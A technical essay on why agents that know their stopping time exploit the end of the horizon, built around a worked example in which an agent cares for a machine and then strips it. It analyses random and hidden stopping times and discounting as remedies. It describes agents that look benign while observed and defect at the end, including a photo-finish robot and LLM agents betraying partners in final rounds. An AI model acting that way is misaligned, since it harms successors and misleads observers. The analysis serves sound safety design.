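# Random and hidden stopping times as a way to remove end-of-horizon incentives

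## How a known end changes what an agent does

A stopping time is the step after which an agent no longer acts or receives reward. An agent that knows its stopping time in advance can often get more reward by acting differently near the end, because nothing that happens afterward affects its reward. This problem occurs in energy planning, repeated games and the training of AI systems. One family of remedies leaves the agent's rewards unchanged and instead makes the stopping time random or hides it from the agent. A very small example shows how a known end causes this problem, and therefore what a remedy has to do.

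### Agents, rewards and horizons

In decision theory and in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error), the agent is whatever chooses the actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setting. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position of a car, and picks an action. It receives a reward, which is a number that can be negative (*Decision-Theoretic Planning*, 2011), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. A policy is stationary if it ignores the step number, so the agent acts the same way in the same situation at step 2 and at step 2,000.

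The best policy depends on the horizon, which is the number of steps over which the agent's reward counts. With a finite horizon, the agent tries to maximize its total expected reward over a fixed number of steps. An infinite horizon has no last step, so the total can grow without bound. The usual solution is to multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Some tasks are certain to end, but nobody can work out beforehand after how many steps. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* calls their horizon indefinite.

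A finite horizon needs no discount factor, since a finite number of bounded rewards has a finite sum, but it does need a boundary condition. Chen and colleagues set the value of everything after the last step to zero, for every policy and every state. For solving the problem, this is only a formal convention, but it also means that a flourishing world and a ruined one are worth the same to the agent once its last step is over.

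Backward induction is the method that starts from this boundary. At the last step the future is worth nothing, so the agent takes whichever action has the largest immediate reward. Once the value of the last step is clear for each state, the step before it becomes easy: for each action, add the immediate reward to the expected value of the state that follows, and choose the action with the largest sum. Then solve the step before that, and so on back to the first. In symbols, with N for the last step,

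V(t, state) = the largest, over all actions, of [reward now + expected V(t + 1, next state)], with V(N + 1, any state) = 0.

### The machine example

An agent controls a machine for ten steps and knows there are ten. At each step, it can run the machine carefully, which earns 1 and leaves the machine unchanged. It can instead strip the machine for parts, which earns 3 at that step and 0 at every later step because there is no machine left.

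V(t) is the most the agent can still earn from step t onwards if the machine is intact. Nothing can be earned after step 10, so V(11) = 0. At step 10, care earns 1 and stripping earns 3, so V(10) = 3. At step 9, care earns 1 and keeps the 3 available for step 10, while stripping still earns 3, so V(9) = 4. By the same reasoning, care is the better choice at every earlier step.

| Step | Care now, best plan afterwards | Strip now | Better choice |
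|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 | strip |
| 9 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | care |
| 8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 | care |
| 7 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 | care |
| … | … | 3 | care |
| 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 3 | care |

So the agent takes care for nine steps and strips the machine at the tenth, for a total of 12. Counting forwards gives the same answer, since stripping at step k earns k − 1 from the careful steps and 3 from the parts. That total, k + 2, is largest at k = 10, and it exceeds the 10 the agent would earn by never stripping the machine.

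At step 9, the agent would already rather strip the machine for 3 than run it carefully through the last two steps for 2. It waits only because it can do better by stripping at step 10, and it takes care of the machine so that there is still something to strip. Someone who watched the first nine steps would see only careful operation and could not predict from it what the agent would do at the tenth.

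The price of the parts hardly matters either, since any price above 1 gives the same policy. Even if the parts sell for 100, the agent waits until step 10 to strip them, because they will still sell for 100 then and it also collects the reward for the careful steps before that. If they sell for only 1.1, it still strips them at the end.

Suppose somebody else takes over the machine at step 11. The agent gained 2 by stripping it, because it got 3 instead of the 1 it would have earned through care. The new owner lost a working machine that would have earned 1 a step for as long as it ran, or 50 over fifty steps. Even an owner who had a use for it for only one step could have stripped it for 3, so in this example the loss always exceeds the gain. But the loss doesn't enter the agent's calculation, where V(11) is 0 whether or not the machine still works, so stripping it is still the agent's best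 choice.

An end-of-horizon incentive is a gain of this sort: one available to an agent only because the consequences of its act fall after its horizon. The "only" supplies a test. Extend the horizon and see whether the gain survives. With an eleventh step, stripping at the tenth earns 3, while care at the tenth and stripping at the eleventh earns 4, so the gain from stripping at step 10 is gone. (It has moved to step 11, of course, which is why a later known end is no cure.)

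### The same incentive in other settings

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues use a problem much like the machine, which they call the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap where it loses 1 at every step from then on. With a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to stay until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the penalties begin. They saw the same pattern in Hopper, a standard test task in which a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to hop along and then throw itself forward as time ran out. The researchers call this a "photo finish", and the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

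The incentive can also affect steps before the last one. In another of their tasks, a car sits in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit, and earns a reward only if it gets there in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 80% but carries a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is plainly better because it succeeds with probability 80% rather than 50%. With plenty of time, the car will almost surely reach the exit by staying in the queue, so overtaking is a needless risk. A crash takes away only the agent's remaining chances of reaching the exit, and these shrink as the limit approaches. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that applies the same mathematics, describes the general pattern, in which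 the optimal policy for a finite horizon doesn't depend on time until a phase close to the end. In the machine task, the first phase lasts nine steps and the final phase lasts one.

Sometimes an agent neglects actions whose benefits would come too late. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes an office robot that earns a reward of 3 for every step with no coffee request outstanding and 1 for every step with no mail waiting. Fetching either item takes one step and delivering it takes another. Mail delivery always succeeds, but coffee delivery succeeds only three times in ten. With three steps left, the robot should fetch the coffee, for an expected reward of 2.43 against 2.00 for the mail, because it will have two tries at delivering it. With two steps left, it should fetch the mail, for an expected reward of 1 against 0.9. Energy planners face the same problem on a larger scale. Power plants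 are built and retired indefinitely, but a model with no end date is intractable, so planners cut it off at some year. *Optimising for the long game* (2025) explains that a plant built near the cut-off bears its full installation cost in the model but gets credit for only a few years of use. The model's choices therefore become more short-sighted as the cut-off nears, a distortion that planners call an end effect.

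*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. In its experiments, a mediator chooses a leader at every step, and an agent qualifies only if it has earned no more than its rival so far. In four-step episodes, the trained agent learned to act fairly at every step except the fourth, after which the mediator chose no more leaders. When the researchers added a stage after the end in which the mediator threatened to transfer reward between the agents, the agent acted fairly at all four steps.

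A known final round can give an agent an incentive to betray its partner, but not every agent acts on it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, betraying the other player always scores higher than cooperating. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model playing three rounds of this game reasoned that no future rounds remained and betrayed its partner in the last one. However, some of the 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) kept cooperating in most of their final rounds.

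### Impatience and mistakes in learning

Impatience can look like the same thing from outside, because an impatient agent also strips the machine for the reward of 3, but it does so at a different time. With a discount factor of one half and no end, stripping at once earns 3, waiting one step and then stripping earns 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, and caring for the machine forever earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. So this agent strips the machine at step 1, and would do so even with a million steps left. The agent in the original example values a reward at step 10 exactly as much as one at step 1, which is why it can wait nine steps before stripping the machine.

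With discounting and an infinite horizon, some optimal policy is always stationary. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* credits this result to Ronald Howard's work of 1960 and gives the intuition that infinitely many steps remain at every stage, so the stage cannot matter. With a fixed horizon, the best policy in general depends on the time, as Chen, Ross and Youssef (2024) note in *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*. A bad act that appears only near the end is therefore probably due to the horizon, while one that appears in the same situation at any step is probably due to the discount factor. Many agents probably have both problems, because practitioners commonly keep the discount factor below 1 even in tasks with a fixed time limit, where the total reward would be finite without discounting, as Pardo and colleagues observe.

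The agent that strips the machine at step 10 has found the optimum, so its behavior is not a mistake in learning either. More training and better information would not stop it, and a less competent learner might well leave the machine alone. An agent that has learned badly, by contrast, earns less than it could by its own measure. Pardo and colleagues showed this by training agents on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, a penalty of 1 point for every move, and three steps per episode. The agent that could see the remaining time learned to stay put when it was too far from either goal. The agent that could not see it set off for the nearest goal regardless and lost points on moves that got it nowhere, because its estimates combined situations that differed only in the time left. Showing the agent the remaining time fixed that error.

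In the photo finish, the designers may have made a mistake, though the agent did not. If they wanted a robot that hops indefinitely and used the time limit only to restart training from varied positions, they scored the agent over the wrong horizon. Pardo and colleagues propose that when the time limit cuts an episode short, the agent should be credited with an estimate of the reward it would have gone on to receive. With that change, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. In the machine example, the same repair would replace V(11) = 0 with the value of an intact machine.

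### Known, random and hidden ends

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows N. A known end is a fixed stopping time that the agent knows in advance. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the limit never varies, the time since the start is enough information. An agent can count that time for itself, so nobody has to announce the end each time.

A random end is a stopping time drawn from a distribution the agent knows. For example, the machine's owner might roll a die after every step and retire the agent on a six. Because the agent knows this rule, it knows its stop chance, even though it doesn't know which step will be its last. The stop chance is the probability that the current step is the last, given that the agent has got this far, and here it is one in six.

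With a hidden end, the owner tells the agent nothing about the stopping time, not even the odds, so the agent has to form its own beliefs. The owner may have chosen the time at random or picked a fixed number, such as 10.

These cases differ in what the agent knows when it acts, regardless of how the number was chosen. If the owner rolls all the dice in advance and announces the result, the agent knows the end, and backward induction works as before. If the owner picks 10 for administrative reasons and doesn't tell the agent, the end is hidden even though it isn't random.

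The proposal to randomise or hide the end targets the starting point of the backward induction. An agent that cannot tell which step is its last can no longer assign zero value to the state it leaves behind, because there may be another step, at which a stripped machine would earn nothing. The aim is for the agent to take care of the machine at every step, including its last, so that whoever takes over finds it working.

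Unlike the mediator's extra stage or the credit for reward beyond a time limit, a random or hidden stopping time doesn't require anyone to estimate what the machine will be worth later or to reward the agent for leaving it intact. This is an advantage where such estimates are hard to get. The drawback is that the possibility of another step must now outweigh a guaranteed payoff of 3. Whether it does depends on how likely the agent thinks that step is, and this probability works like a discount factor.

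## Why a constant chance of stopping equals discounting

Suppose again that the machine's owner rolls a die after every step and retires the agent on a six, so that the stop chance h is 1/6. The agent always takes step 1, reaches step 2 with probability 5/6, and reaches step 3 with probability 25/36. At the start, a reward of 1 at step 3 is therefore worth 25/36 to the agent, because it collects the reward only if it is still running. Now suppose a second agent never stops but discounts each reward, multiplying it by 5/6 for every step of delay. It also values that reward at 25/36. Both agents assign the same value to every reward at every step, so they rank all plans in the same order.

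### The proof

Let N be the stopping time, and let r(t) be the reward the agent gets at step t if it is still running. A run that ends after step n pays r(1) + ... + r(n). Averaging over all the possible lengths gives

E[total] = P(N = 1) · E[r(1)]
+ P(N = 2) · (E[r(1)] + E[r(2)])
+ P(N = 3) · (E[r(1)] + E[r(2)] + E[r(3)]) + ...

Now collect the terms by reward instead of by length. E[r(1)] appears in every line, so its weight is the probability that the run lasts at least one step, which is 1. E[r(2)] appears in every line except the first, so its weight is P(N ≥ 2). Continuing in this way,

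E[total] = sum over t of P(N ≥ t) · E[r(t)].

In words, the expected undiscounted reward up to a random stop is the sum over steps of the probability of still running times the expected reward at that step. To be running at step t, the agent must have survived t − 1 chances of being stopped. If each of those chances is h, then P(N ≥ t) = (1 − h)^(t−1). Write γ for the continuation probability 1 − h, and the sum becomes

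E[total] = E[r(1)] + γ · E[r(2)] + γ² · E[r(3)] + ...

This is the total discounted reward for an agent that has discount factor γ and never stops. (Reordering the infinite sum doesn't change its value here, because the rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum.) If every reward is 1, the total reward in a run is the number of steps, so the same formula gives the mean length of a run, 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ) = 1/h. With the die, the agent lasts six steps on average.

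Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) prove the result by this exchange of sums in Lemma 2.2 of *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*. In *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Fox (2016) gives a four-line version and remarks that people often mistake the discounted setting for one with an infinite horizon. Under the stopping interpretation, runs have no maximum length, but every run ends with probability 1.

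A different proof compares the two agents one step at a time. Russo (2017) sets it as an exercise in *Homework 2*, for a course on dynamic programming. For the agent that may be stopped, the value of a state is the reward now, plus (1 − h) times the expected value of the next state, plus h times zero. For the impatient agent, it is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With γ = 1 − h, the two equations are identical, so every policy has the same value in both problems from every starting state.

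The equation contains no step number. Because a constant chance of stopping is memoryless, an agent that has survived a thousand steps faces the same problem it faced at step 1. The earlier result that some stationary policy is optimal under discounting therefore applies here too. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* prove that, with finitely many states and actions, no rule that uses the whole history or coin flips can do better. A memoryless random end gives the agent no reason to save harm for late in the run, though the agent may still do harm.

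The idea goes back to the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In these games, two opponents move between positions and collect payments, and every pair of moves has some positive chance of ending the game. That chance keeps the total finite, as a discount factor would. Shapley let it depend on the position and the moves. When it is constant, the game is equivalent to one with discounted payments. For a single agent, Ribera Borrell and colleagues trace the observation to Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes.

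### The machine with a random end

An agent that takes care of the machine at every step earns 1 a step for as long as it runs, so its expected total is 1/h. Stripping the machine at once earns 3, whatever happens afterward. Taking care for a while and then stripping can't earn more on average than the better of these two options, although it did when the agent knew there were ten steps.

Consider the plan of stripping at step k. It differs from permanent care only if the agent gets as far as step k, which has probability γ^(k−1). From there on, the agent collects 3 instead of the 1/h that further care would be worth. The plan's expected total is therefore

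1/h + γ^(k−1) · (3 − 1/h).

If h is below 1/3, then 1/h is more than 3 and the bracket is negative. Stripping is then a loss at any step, and delaying it only makes the loss less likely, so the agent's best plan is never to strip. If h is above 1/3, the bracket is positive and stripping is a gain, so the agent's best plan is to strip at the first step, the only one it is sure to reach.

| Stop chance h | Mean length | Care at every step | Strip at step 1 | Best plan |
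|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | never strip |
| 1/6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | never strip |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | all plans tie |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | strip at step 1 |

With a 1/10 chance of stopping at each step, the agent runs for ten steps on average, the same as in the original example. It earns 10 on average and leaves a working machine, whereas with the known end it earned 12 and left a stripped one. The agent loses the 2 it used to gain by stripping the machine at the end, and whoever takes over the machine is much better off.

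If the stop chance is too high, the remedy fails and the result is worse than the original problem. In this example, an agent that knows the run will end after two steps takes care of the machine at step 1 and strips it at step 2, but if the end is random with a mean length of two steps, the agent strips the machine at step 1. A quarter of these random runs last three steps or more, and in all of them the owner still has an agent in charge after the machine is gone.

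The price of the parts hardly mattered with a known end, but now the agent leaves the machine alone only if 1/h exceeds that price. If the parts sell for 100, the chance of stopping at each step must be below 1/100, so the agent will run for more than 100 steps on average. An owner who uses a random end therefore has to know roughly how large a one-off gain the agent could find, and be willing to let it run for long enough. In an office or a factory, the owner may not know very well how large that gain could be or how long they are willing to let the agent run.

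### What the equivalence assumes

The proof relies on several assumptions, and each of them can fail in practice.

1. The stop chance is the same at every step, and the agent knows it. If it varies, P(N ≥ t) is still the right weight for step t, but the weights no longer shrink by a constant factor, and the best action can depend on the step number again.

2. The stop does not depend on the state of the environment or on the agent's actions. The proof needs this because it averages the reward at step t as if surviving to step t carried no information about that reward. Many real stops are different. In one simulation by Ribera Borrell and colleagues, a run ends when a car reaches a hilltop, and the typical length falls from about 10,000 steps to about 100 as the car learns to drive. An agent that can affect its own stop may also have a reason to do so.

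3. The agent receives nothing after the stop, good or bad. This is the same zero as V(11) = 0 in the original example. A random end hides from the agent where the zero will fall, but the zero is still there. At a stop chance of 1/10, the agent takes care of the machine because it will probably need the machine itself, and the benefit to the next owner is a by-product.

4. The agent cares only about its expected total. Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds only in expectation.

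We can test the last assumption with the machine. If the chance of stopping at each step is h = 1/10, an agent that always runs the machine with care has a discounted total of exactly 10. If the owner instead stops the agent at random, its total is the number of steps it lasts, which also averages 10 but has a standard deviation of √(1 − h)/h, or about 9.5. In 19% of runs, the agent lasts only one or two steps and gets less than the 3 it could have had by stripping the machine immediately.

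Discounting and real random stops lead a risk-neutral agent to the same choice, but they can lead a risk-averse agent to opposite ones. Suppose the agent maximizes the expected square root of its total, so that each extra point matters less than the one before, and the stop chance is 0.3, just below the threshold. Stripping the machine at once gives 3 points, whose square root is about 1.73. If the agent discounts, care gives a certain total of 3.33, whose square root is about 1.83, so the agent takes care. If the stops are real, care still gives 3.33 on average, but the average square root is only about 1.70. Planning to strip the machine at any later step also gives an average below 1.73, so the agent strips it at step 1.

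The risk-averse agent's policy also stops being stationary. If the same agent starts with 20 points, permanent care is worth about 4.82 to it, against 4.80 for stripping at once, because the risk in a gamble over a few points hardly matters to an agent that already has 20. Its best action therefore depends on what it has already earned, and a memoryless stop no longer guarantees that it acts the same way early and late.

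### Paying only for the last round

Experimental economists have the same problem. They want to study games with no last round, but nobody can play one in a laboratory, so they end the game after each round with a fixed probability. The theory they are testing usually gives players a separate utility for each round's payoff and adds these up with discounting. But the participants get all their money in one sum at the end. If they are risk averse, they will judge the whole sum, so they will be playing a different game from the one in the theory.

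*A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games* (Chandrasekhar and Xandri, 2022) cites a 2018 survey by Azrieli and colleagues in which 56% of the experiments paid participants for all rounds, which is valid only if the participants are risk neutral. Another 37.5% paid for one or several rounds picked at random. This avoids adding up the payoffs, but it gives too much weight to the early rounds, because round 1 always takes place and later rounds often don't. With a stop chance of one half, for example, round 1 has a 69% chance of being the paid round, round 2 has 19% and round 3 has 7%. Each weight should be half the one before, but round 2 has less than a third of the weight of round 1.

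The solution is to pay for the last round only. The probability that round t turns out to be the last is h · γ^(t−1), since the game has to survive t − 1 draws and then end. If u is the participant's utility for money, the expected utility is

h · [u(r(1)) + γ · u(r(2)) + γ² · u(r(3)) + ...].

The bracket is the discounted sum of utilities that the theory calls for, and multiplying it by the constant h doesn't change which plan is best. Participants never add one round's payoff to another's, so the equivalence holds whatever the shape of u.

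Under this scheme, an agent that always takes care of the machine gets 1 for certain, because every round pays 1. An agent that strips it at step 1 gets 3 if that step is the last and nothing otherwise, which is worth 3h on average. Care therefore has the higher average payoff when h is below 1/3, the same threshold as before. The payment rule does change which choice is risky, because care was the gamble when all rounds paid and stripping is now. At a stop chance of 0.3, the agent with the square-root utility prefers care, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 0.52 for stripping.

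Chandrasekhar and Xandri prove that last-round payment is the only scheme that reproduces the intended preferences for every game and every utility function in the large class they study. Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2012), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, independently reached the same view of last-round payment and report that their experiments with a repeated prisoner's dilemma support the theory. But an earlier working paper from the same project, *Payment schemes in random termination experimental games*, found that paying for all rounds appeared to be the best way to get far-sighted behavior. So last-round payment has the better theoretical case, but its advantage in practice probably depends on how risk averse the participants are and how well they understand the rule.

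### A missing factor in training

Standard reinforcement learning methods maximize expected reward, so risk attitudes don't break the equivalence there. But most researchers discount the rewards and let training runs continue instead of stopping them at random, because random stops make the results noisier. For the careful agent with a stop chance of 1/10, estimating its expected total of 10 with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 9,000 randomly stopped runs. A single discounted run, cut off after fifty steps, comes within about 0.05 of that total.

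If discounting and stopping are equivalent, this choice should not affect what the agent learns. In many common methods it does, because they leave out part of the discounting. These are policy-gradient methods, in which the policy is a formula with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, and training repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that raises the expected total. For a discounted total, the correct direction is the expected value of

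sum over t of γ^(t−1) · (the change in the parameters that makes the action at step t more likely) · (the value of that action).

Discounting enters this formula twice. The value of the action discounts later rewards back to step t, and the factor γ^(t−1) discounts step t back to the start of the run. (Most papers number the steps from 0 and write this factor as γ^t.)

When runs really do stop at random, the programmer doesn't need to add the second discount. Only a fraction γ^(t−1) of runs reach step t, so each step already has the right weight in the training data. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) describes a sampling procedure that uses this fact to draw states with the discounted weights. The procedure draws a random run length with stop chance 1 − γ at each step, runs the policy for that long and keeps the final state. Without random stops, step 1,000 appears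 as often as step 1, and the programmer has to weight step t by γ^(t−1).

Programmers mostly omit the factor that gives later steps less weight. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that none of them include it. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions the omission. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) says the usual reason is that training is more stable and less noisy without the factor. This is plausible, because with γ = 0.99, step 1,000 would get about 0.00004 times the weight of step 1, so the algorithm would learn almost nothing from most of a long run.

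Nota and Thomas proved that the shortened update need not be the slope of any function, so in general it doesn't maximize anything, not even a total with a different discount. Their proof uses the standard fact that if an update with two parameters follows the slope of a smooth function, the effect of the first parameter on the second part of the update must equal the effect of the second parameter on the first part. In a task where the agent earns 1 only by choosing correctly twice in a row, these two effects differ by an amount proportional to the stop chance, 1 − γ, so the mismatch in this task disappears only when there is no discounting.

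In another of their examples, leaving out the factor leads the agent to the worst possible policy. The agent chooses twice between actions A and B, and a single parameter controls both choices, so it cannot learn to choose differently the second time. On the first choice, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. On the second, A gives −2 and then 100, while B gives 2 and then −100. Always choosing A is best. Nota and Thomas set γ to 0, which corresponds to an agent that is certain to be stopped after its first step. If the stops were real, the second choice would never occur in training and the agent would learn A. Without the missing factor, the second choice counts as much as the first, but the agent still values it with γ = 0 and so ignores the gain or loss of 100 that follows. The second choice then favors B by more than the first favors A, so training drives the agent toward always choosing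 B, which is worst with or without discounting. They chose γ = 0 for simplicity and report that similar examples exist for values such as 0.99, if the task is long enough.

How much this matters for ordinary training is less clear. In a revision of October 2026, Nota and Thomas stress that their theorem covers the basic update, and that the full algorithms differ from it in other ways. They also accept that these algorithms work well in practice and call the reason an open question. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) partly answer it in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*. If the policy has separate parameters for every state, and every state can occur at the start of a run, training without the factor still reaches the best possible total. The weights on the states affect only how fast it gets there. For policies whose states share parameters, as in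 a neural network, they show that the error in the update's direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. At lower values of γ, the error can still leave training with no signal to improve. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) constructs a task with two states and γ = 1/2 in which the expected update without the factor is exactly zero at a point where the true slope is −1/16.

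Restoring the factor doesn't always improve results. Wang and colleagues describe 2022 experiments in which Zhang and colleagues restored it in PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and the version without it did better on some tasks. Zhang's team suggested that late steps help the network learn useful features of its environment, even though they should count for little in the total.

The problem doesn't affect the machine example, because the agent has a real choice only when the machine is intact. Changing the weight on that one state changes the size of the update but not its direction, so the threshold stays at 1/3. In a task with many states and a neural network, a designer who sets γ = 0.99 can't assume that the trained agent will act as if it faced a 1% chance of being stopped at every step. One way to get the correct weights is to stop training runs at random with that probability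 at each step and add up the rewards without discounting. The omitted factor is then 1 at every step, so leaving it out has no effect, but the reward totals are noisier.

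## Stopping chances that change over time or are unknown

If a die roll after each step decides whether a run stops, the chance of stopping is always the same and the agent can work it out. In many real cases, the chance changes over time or is unknown. A grant may end in any year but cannot run past its tenth, an employee is less likely to be dismissed after probation, and an owner may keep the odds private. The agent can then again have a reason to behave differently early and late in a run.

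### The only memoryless distribution

Suppose an agent's prospects never change with age, so that an agent that has survived s chances of being stopped is as likely to survive t more as a new agent is to survive its first t. Write S(t) for the probability of surviving t chances. Surviving s + t of them means surviving s and then t more, so

S(s + t) = S(s) · S(t).

Setting s = 1 repeatedly gives S(t) = S(1)^t. Since S(1) is the continuation probability γ, P(N ≥ t) = S(t − 1) = γ^(t−1). This is the geometric distribution, which the die produces, and it is the only memoryless distribution in discrete time.

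With any distribution other than the geometric, the stop chance must differ between at least two steps that the agent can reach. Suppose the chance is 10% after one step and 40% after another, and at either step the agent may be offered a choice between 1 now and 1.3 at the next step. Where the stop chance is 10%, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so the agent waits. Where it is 40%, waiting is worth 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78, so the agent takes the 1. The two situations differ only in the step number. The same construction works for any two unequal stop chances, so every non-geometric distribution has some task in which the best policy depends on the step number. *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon* (Iida and Mori, 1996) gives a two-state example in which the stop chance changes only once, at the second stage, and no stationary policy is optimal, even if randomized policies are allowed.

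Some tasks are unaffected, however. If the stop chance varies between 1/10 and 1/5, the agent in the machine example still does best by taking care at every step.

### Discounting by the chance of still running

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) uses the weights D(t) = P(N ≥ t) as a discount function. These weights stay correct when the chance of stopping varies, and they start at 1 and can fall in any pattern.

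D(t) is the weight of step t as seen from the start. An agent that has reached step t knows that it has got that far, so it divides all the later weights by D(t). The factor between one step and the next is then

D(t + 1) / D(t) = P(N ≥ t + 1) / P(N ≥ t) = 1 − (stop chance at step t),

and the rule for backward induction becomes

V(t, state) = the largest, over all actions, of [reward now + D(t + 1)/D(t) · expected V(t + 1, next state)].

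With the die, the factor is γ at every step, so it doesn't depend on the step number. If the end is known, the factor is 1 until the last step and then 0, which brings back the original end-of-horizon incentives.

If the distribution has no upper limit, there is no last step from which to start the induction. Iida and Mori show that cutting the problem off at a late enough step still gives a best first action if the mean stopping time is finite and there are finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm tries later and later cut-offs until one action's lead is too big for anything beyond the cut-off to overturn, or until the possible loss is small enough to ignore. The agent takes the leading action, moves to the next step and solves the problem again from there.

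For the machine there is a simpler test. At step t, permanent care is worth the agent's expected number of remaining steps, counting the current one:

m(t) = [D(t) + D(t + 1) + D(t + 2) + ...] / D(t).

If m(t) is at least 3 at every step the agent can reach, the agent never gains by stripping the machine. If m(t) is below 3 at even one of those steps, the agent does better by caring for the machine until then and stripping it than by caring for it permanently. With the die, m(t) is always 1/h, so the owner only has to compare 1/h with 3. With other distributions, the owner also has to check the late steps, where m(t) tends to fall below 3.

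### A random end with a last possible step

Suppose the owner picks a whole number from 1 to 10 uniformly at random and retires the agent after that step. The agent knows the rule but not the number. It reaches step t with probability (11 − t)/10, and if it does, the chance that it stops after that step is 1/(11 − t). An agent at step 10 knows this is its last step, so backward induction can start from that step.

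| Step | Runs that reach it | Stop chance | Care now, best plan afterwards | Strip now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 3 | strip |
| 9 | 20% | 1/2 | 1 + 1/2 · 3 = 2.5 | 3 | strip |
| 8 | 30% | 1/3 | 1 + 2/3 · 3 = 3 | 3 | tie |
| 7 | 40% | 1/4 | 1 + 3/4 · 3 = 3.25 | 3 | care |
| 6 | 50% | 1/5 | 1 + 4/5 · 3.25 = 3.6 | 3 | care |
| … | … | … | … | 3 | care |
| 1 | 100% | 1/10 | 5.8 | 3 | care |

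The agent is indifferent at step 8 and strips the machine at step 9, one step earlier than under a known end at step 10. But only one run in five reaches step 9. In the other four, the owner gets back a working machine, assuming the agent takes care when it is indifferent. The agent also gains less from stripping the machine. It expects 5.8 from this plan and 5.5 from permanent care, a gain of 0.3, compared with 2 under the known end.

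In the table, waiting one more step earns the agent 1 but puts the 3 at risk, so the agent waits as long as three times the stop chance is below 1. Looking one step ahead is enough when the stop chance is rising. The price of the parts now strongly affects when the agent strips the machine. At a price of 6, it does so at step 6, which half the runs reach. At any price above 10, it does so at step 1. Under a known end, it would have waited until step 10 in both cases, so the uniform end can be the worse choice if the owner has underestimated the price.

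A longer range helps. If the owner picks the last step from 1 to 100, the agent strips the machine at step 99, which only 2% of runs reach. A die with a cap works even better. Suppose the owner rolls a die each step and retires the agent on a six, or at step 20 regardless. At step 19, waiting is worth 1 + 5/6 · 3 = 3.5, so the agent strips the machine only at step 20, which about 3% of runs reach. Almost every real system has such a cap, because budgets and hardware run out. The incentive remains at the cap, but the owner can make it rare for a run to get that far.

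### Learning the distribution from experience

So far the agent has known the distribution. Mandal and colleagues study a program that starts out ignorant of how its environment works and learns over many runs. They measure its regret, which is the total reward the best policy would have earned over those runs minus what the program did earn. Let there be S states, A actions and T runs. For a memoryless end, their algorithm keeps the regret to about

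√(S · A · T) / (1 − γ)^1.5

once T is large enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a heavy-tailed end, where P(N ≥ t) = 1/t^p and very long runs are rare but not negligible, the regret grows as T^(p/(2p−1)), which is T^(2/3) when p = 2.

Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per run. Halving the guaranteed shortfall takes four times as many runs if the end is memoryless, and eight times as many in the heavy-tailed case with p = 2.

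The algorithm uses backward induction with the factor D(t + 1)/D(t), starting from a cutoff after which the remaining weights have a negligible sum. It also adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The cutoff requires the weights to have a finite sum, which is equivalent to the stopping time having a finite mean.

If the distribution is also unknown, the program can estimate it. The algorithm divides the runs into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. After each block it calculates the share of runs that lasted at least t steps and uses that share as D(t) in the next block. For a memoryless end, the regret bound stays the same apart from logarithms. For the heavy-tailed end with p = 2, it worsens to T^(3/4), so halving the bound on the average shortfall per run takes sixteen times as many runs. These bounds assume that the program is given a suitable cut-off. Mandal and colleagues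 suggest trying cut-offs of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and using a standard method to select among them.

In the machine example, an agent that replaced the random end with its mean would plan to strip the machine at the mean stopping time. Mandal and colleagues compared their algorithm with a standard one that was given a fixed end, using a small simulation of a taxi that picks up and delivers passengers, with 100 runs in each of ten trials. When the stops were memoryless with a mean of 20 steps, the standard algorithm had more regret than theirs whether the fixed end was 10, 20 or 30 steps. When the stops were heavy-tailed, their algorithm only matched the best of the fixed guesses.

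The bounds compare the program with the best policy for somebody who knows the distribution. A lemma in the paper extends them to a tougher standard, the reward of an agent that knows the length of each run in advance, but this claim needs a correction. The machine with the uniform end seems to be a counterexample. An agent that knew N would strip at its last step and earn N + 2, or 7.5 on average. Without that knowledge no agent can average more than 5.8, however long it learns, so knowing the stop in advance raises the best average reward by 1.7.

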